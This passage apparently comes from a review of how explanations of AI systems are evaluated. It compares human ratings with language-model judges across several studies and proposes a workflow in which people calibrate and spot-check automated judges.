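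Sixteen people, mostly PhD students, used ExCritique for ten minutes and a spreadsheet-like display of the same information for another ten. They reported an average of 2.4 potential problems when using ExCritique and 1.7 when using the spreadsheet (p = 0.04). Nobody verified the problems independently, so some may have been false alarms. Participants felt ExCritique helped them understand the explanations and scores better, but their ratings of its efficiency and of their trust in the scores were not significantly higher.

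Participants also found faults in the scores, which may be the best reason to show how a program calculated them. To calculate contrastiveness, for example, the program first blanks out the possible answers. This removes most of the content from an explanation of why a shirt is white rather than black, so a low score is weak evidence about the explanation's quality.

### How closely model judges match people

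*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* has the largest recent comparison of ratings by people and language models. A language model wrote explanations of film recommendations from different kinds of information. Then 216 people and 14 language models, including the one that wrote the explanations, rated them from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as transparency and persuasiveness. The table gives the average ratings.

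| What the writing model received | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| The user is a layperson, and the goal is transparency | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| The same, plus films the user had watched | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| The user is a layperson, plus films the user had watched | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Only films the user had watched | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| Only the recommender's actual reason | 3.12 | 2.61 |

People and models agree about which kind of explanation is worst but not about which is best, where the differences are small. For individual explanations, the closest model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.41 with people's. Larger models generally matched people better than smaller ones.

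People's favourite explanations came from a model that had no information about the user's taste or how the recommender had chosen the film, so it made up reasons. Both people and models rated the explanations based on the actual reason lowest. A judge that matched people's ratings perfectly would therefore give high scores to made-up reasons, and calibrating it on more ratings of this kind would not help. The researchers recommend checking the facts separately.

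Longer explanations also received higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.46 for people and 0.51 for models. Both groups rated harder-to-read text higher, and models did so more strongly. However, the explanations based on the actual reason were also the shortest, at about 28 words, so the study can't separate a preference for length from a preference for content. Either way, ratings like these would push developers away from conciseness, which is a criterion in Rubrik's Cube.

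*XAI-Arena* reports a rank correlation of 0.69 between GPT-5.4's ratings and those of 48 people, but this figure combines four explanations and eight qualities. It could be high because GPT-5.4 and people both rate explanations as easier to understand than to act on, even if they rank the explanations differently. For single qualities, the correlations ranged from 1.00 for simplicity to −0.89 for actionability, although each covers only four explanations. GPT-5.4's ratings of faithfulness were almost unrelated to a deletion score (−0.13). GPT-5.4 read the explanations but didn't test them on the model being explained, so it had little basis for judging which were faithful.

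Automated judges can also agree with one another without agreeing with people. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) used three models to judge language models' explanations of their own answers. Two judges' trustworthiness ratings had a correlation of 0.86, while the third judge's ratings had almost no correlation with either. No judge's ratings correlated significantly with the human ratings. The highest correlation with the human ratings was 0.50, for coherence, and its p-value implies only about 12 data points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

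Specialist subjects may be harder for automated judges. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome Classification* (2026), models judged whether extracts from human-rights cases were enough to explain the predicted outcomes. Their agreement with a legal expert was at best fair (0.2 to 0.4, where 0 is chance), though the sample of 30 documents was too small for a reliable estimate. The expert's judgements were stable, while the models often disagreed about the same document.

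How closely model judges match people also depends on the criterion. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compared model judges with 12 people on 24 explanations of software failures. Agreement was high on criteria about causes and what to do next, but lower on brevity. The people were never unanimous about brevity, so researchers would have to specify how much detail a particular reader wants before a better judge could solve the problem.

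### Dividing the work

An automated judge with known weaknesses can still save people a lot of time. The professor interviewed for ExCritique described the basic method, and *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025) applied it to 180 explanations of how background information should affect a forecast. People rated 60 of them, the researchers compared the judges' ratings with the majority vote, and the judges then rated the full set.

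The people who provide the ratings should come from the group that will use the explanations. For example, prompting an automated judge to act as a doctor can't replace ratings from doctors. The judge's ratings should be compared with people's separately for each criterion, because good overall agreement can hide poor agreement on actionability or brevity. Sixty ratings also give only a rough estimate of agreement. If a judge agreed with people on 48 of 60 explanations (80%), its true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70% to 90%.

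Some criteria will fail this test, and people should keep judging those. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), which evaluates explanations of the internal workings of models, drops one criterion from its official scores because agreement on it was too low. For the others, it uses two judges and takes the lower score.

Once the judge is in use, people should recheck the cases where it disagrees with a second judge. They should also recheck a random sample of the cases where the two agree, because checking only disagreements misses every mistake the judges share. Suppose the judges give verdicts on 1,000 explanations and disagree on 150. People recheck those 150 and a random 85 of the other 850, and find that both judges were wrong about 17 of the 85, or 20%. This suggests about 170 shared mistakes among the 850, though the true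 number could be anywhere from about 100 to 240.

The random checks have to continue because of Goodhart's law. Developers who tune their explanations to raise the judge's scores may find faults that the judge doesn't detect. The people doing the checks also need more than the explanation itself. They would have to see the recommender's actual reason to catch an invented reason for a film recommendation, and they would need to test what the model does when the applicant's debts change to catch an unfaithful explanation of a loan refusal.
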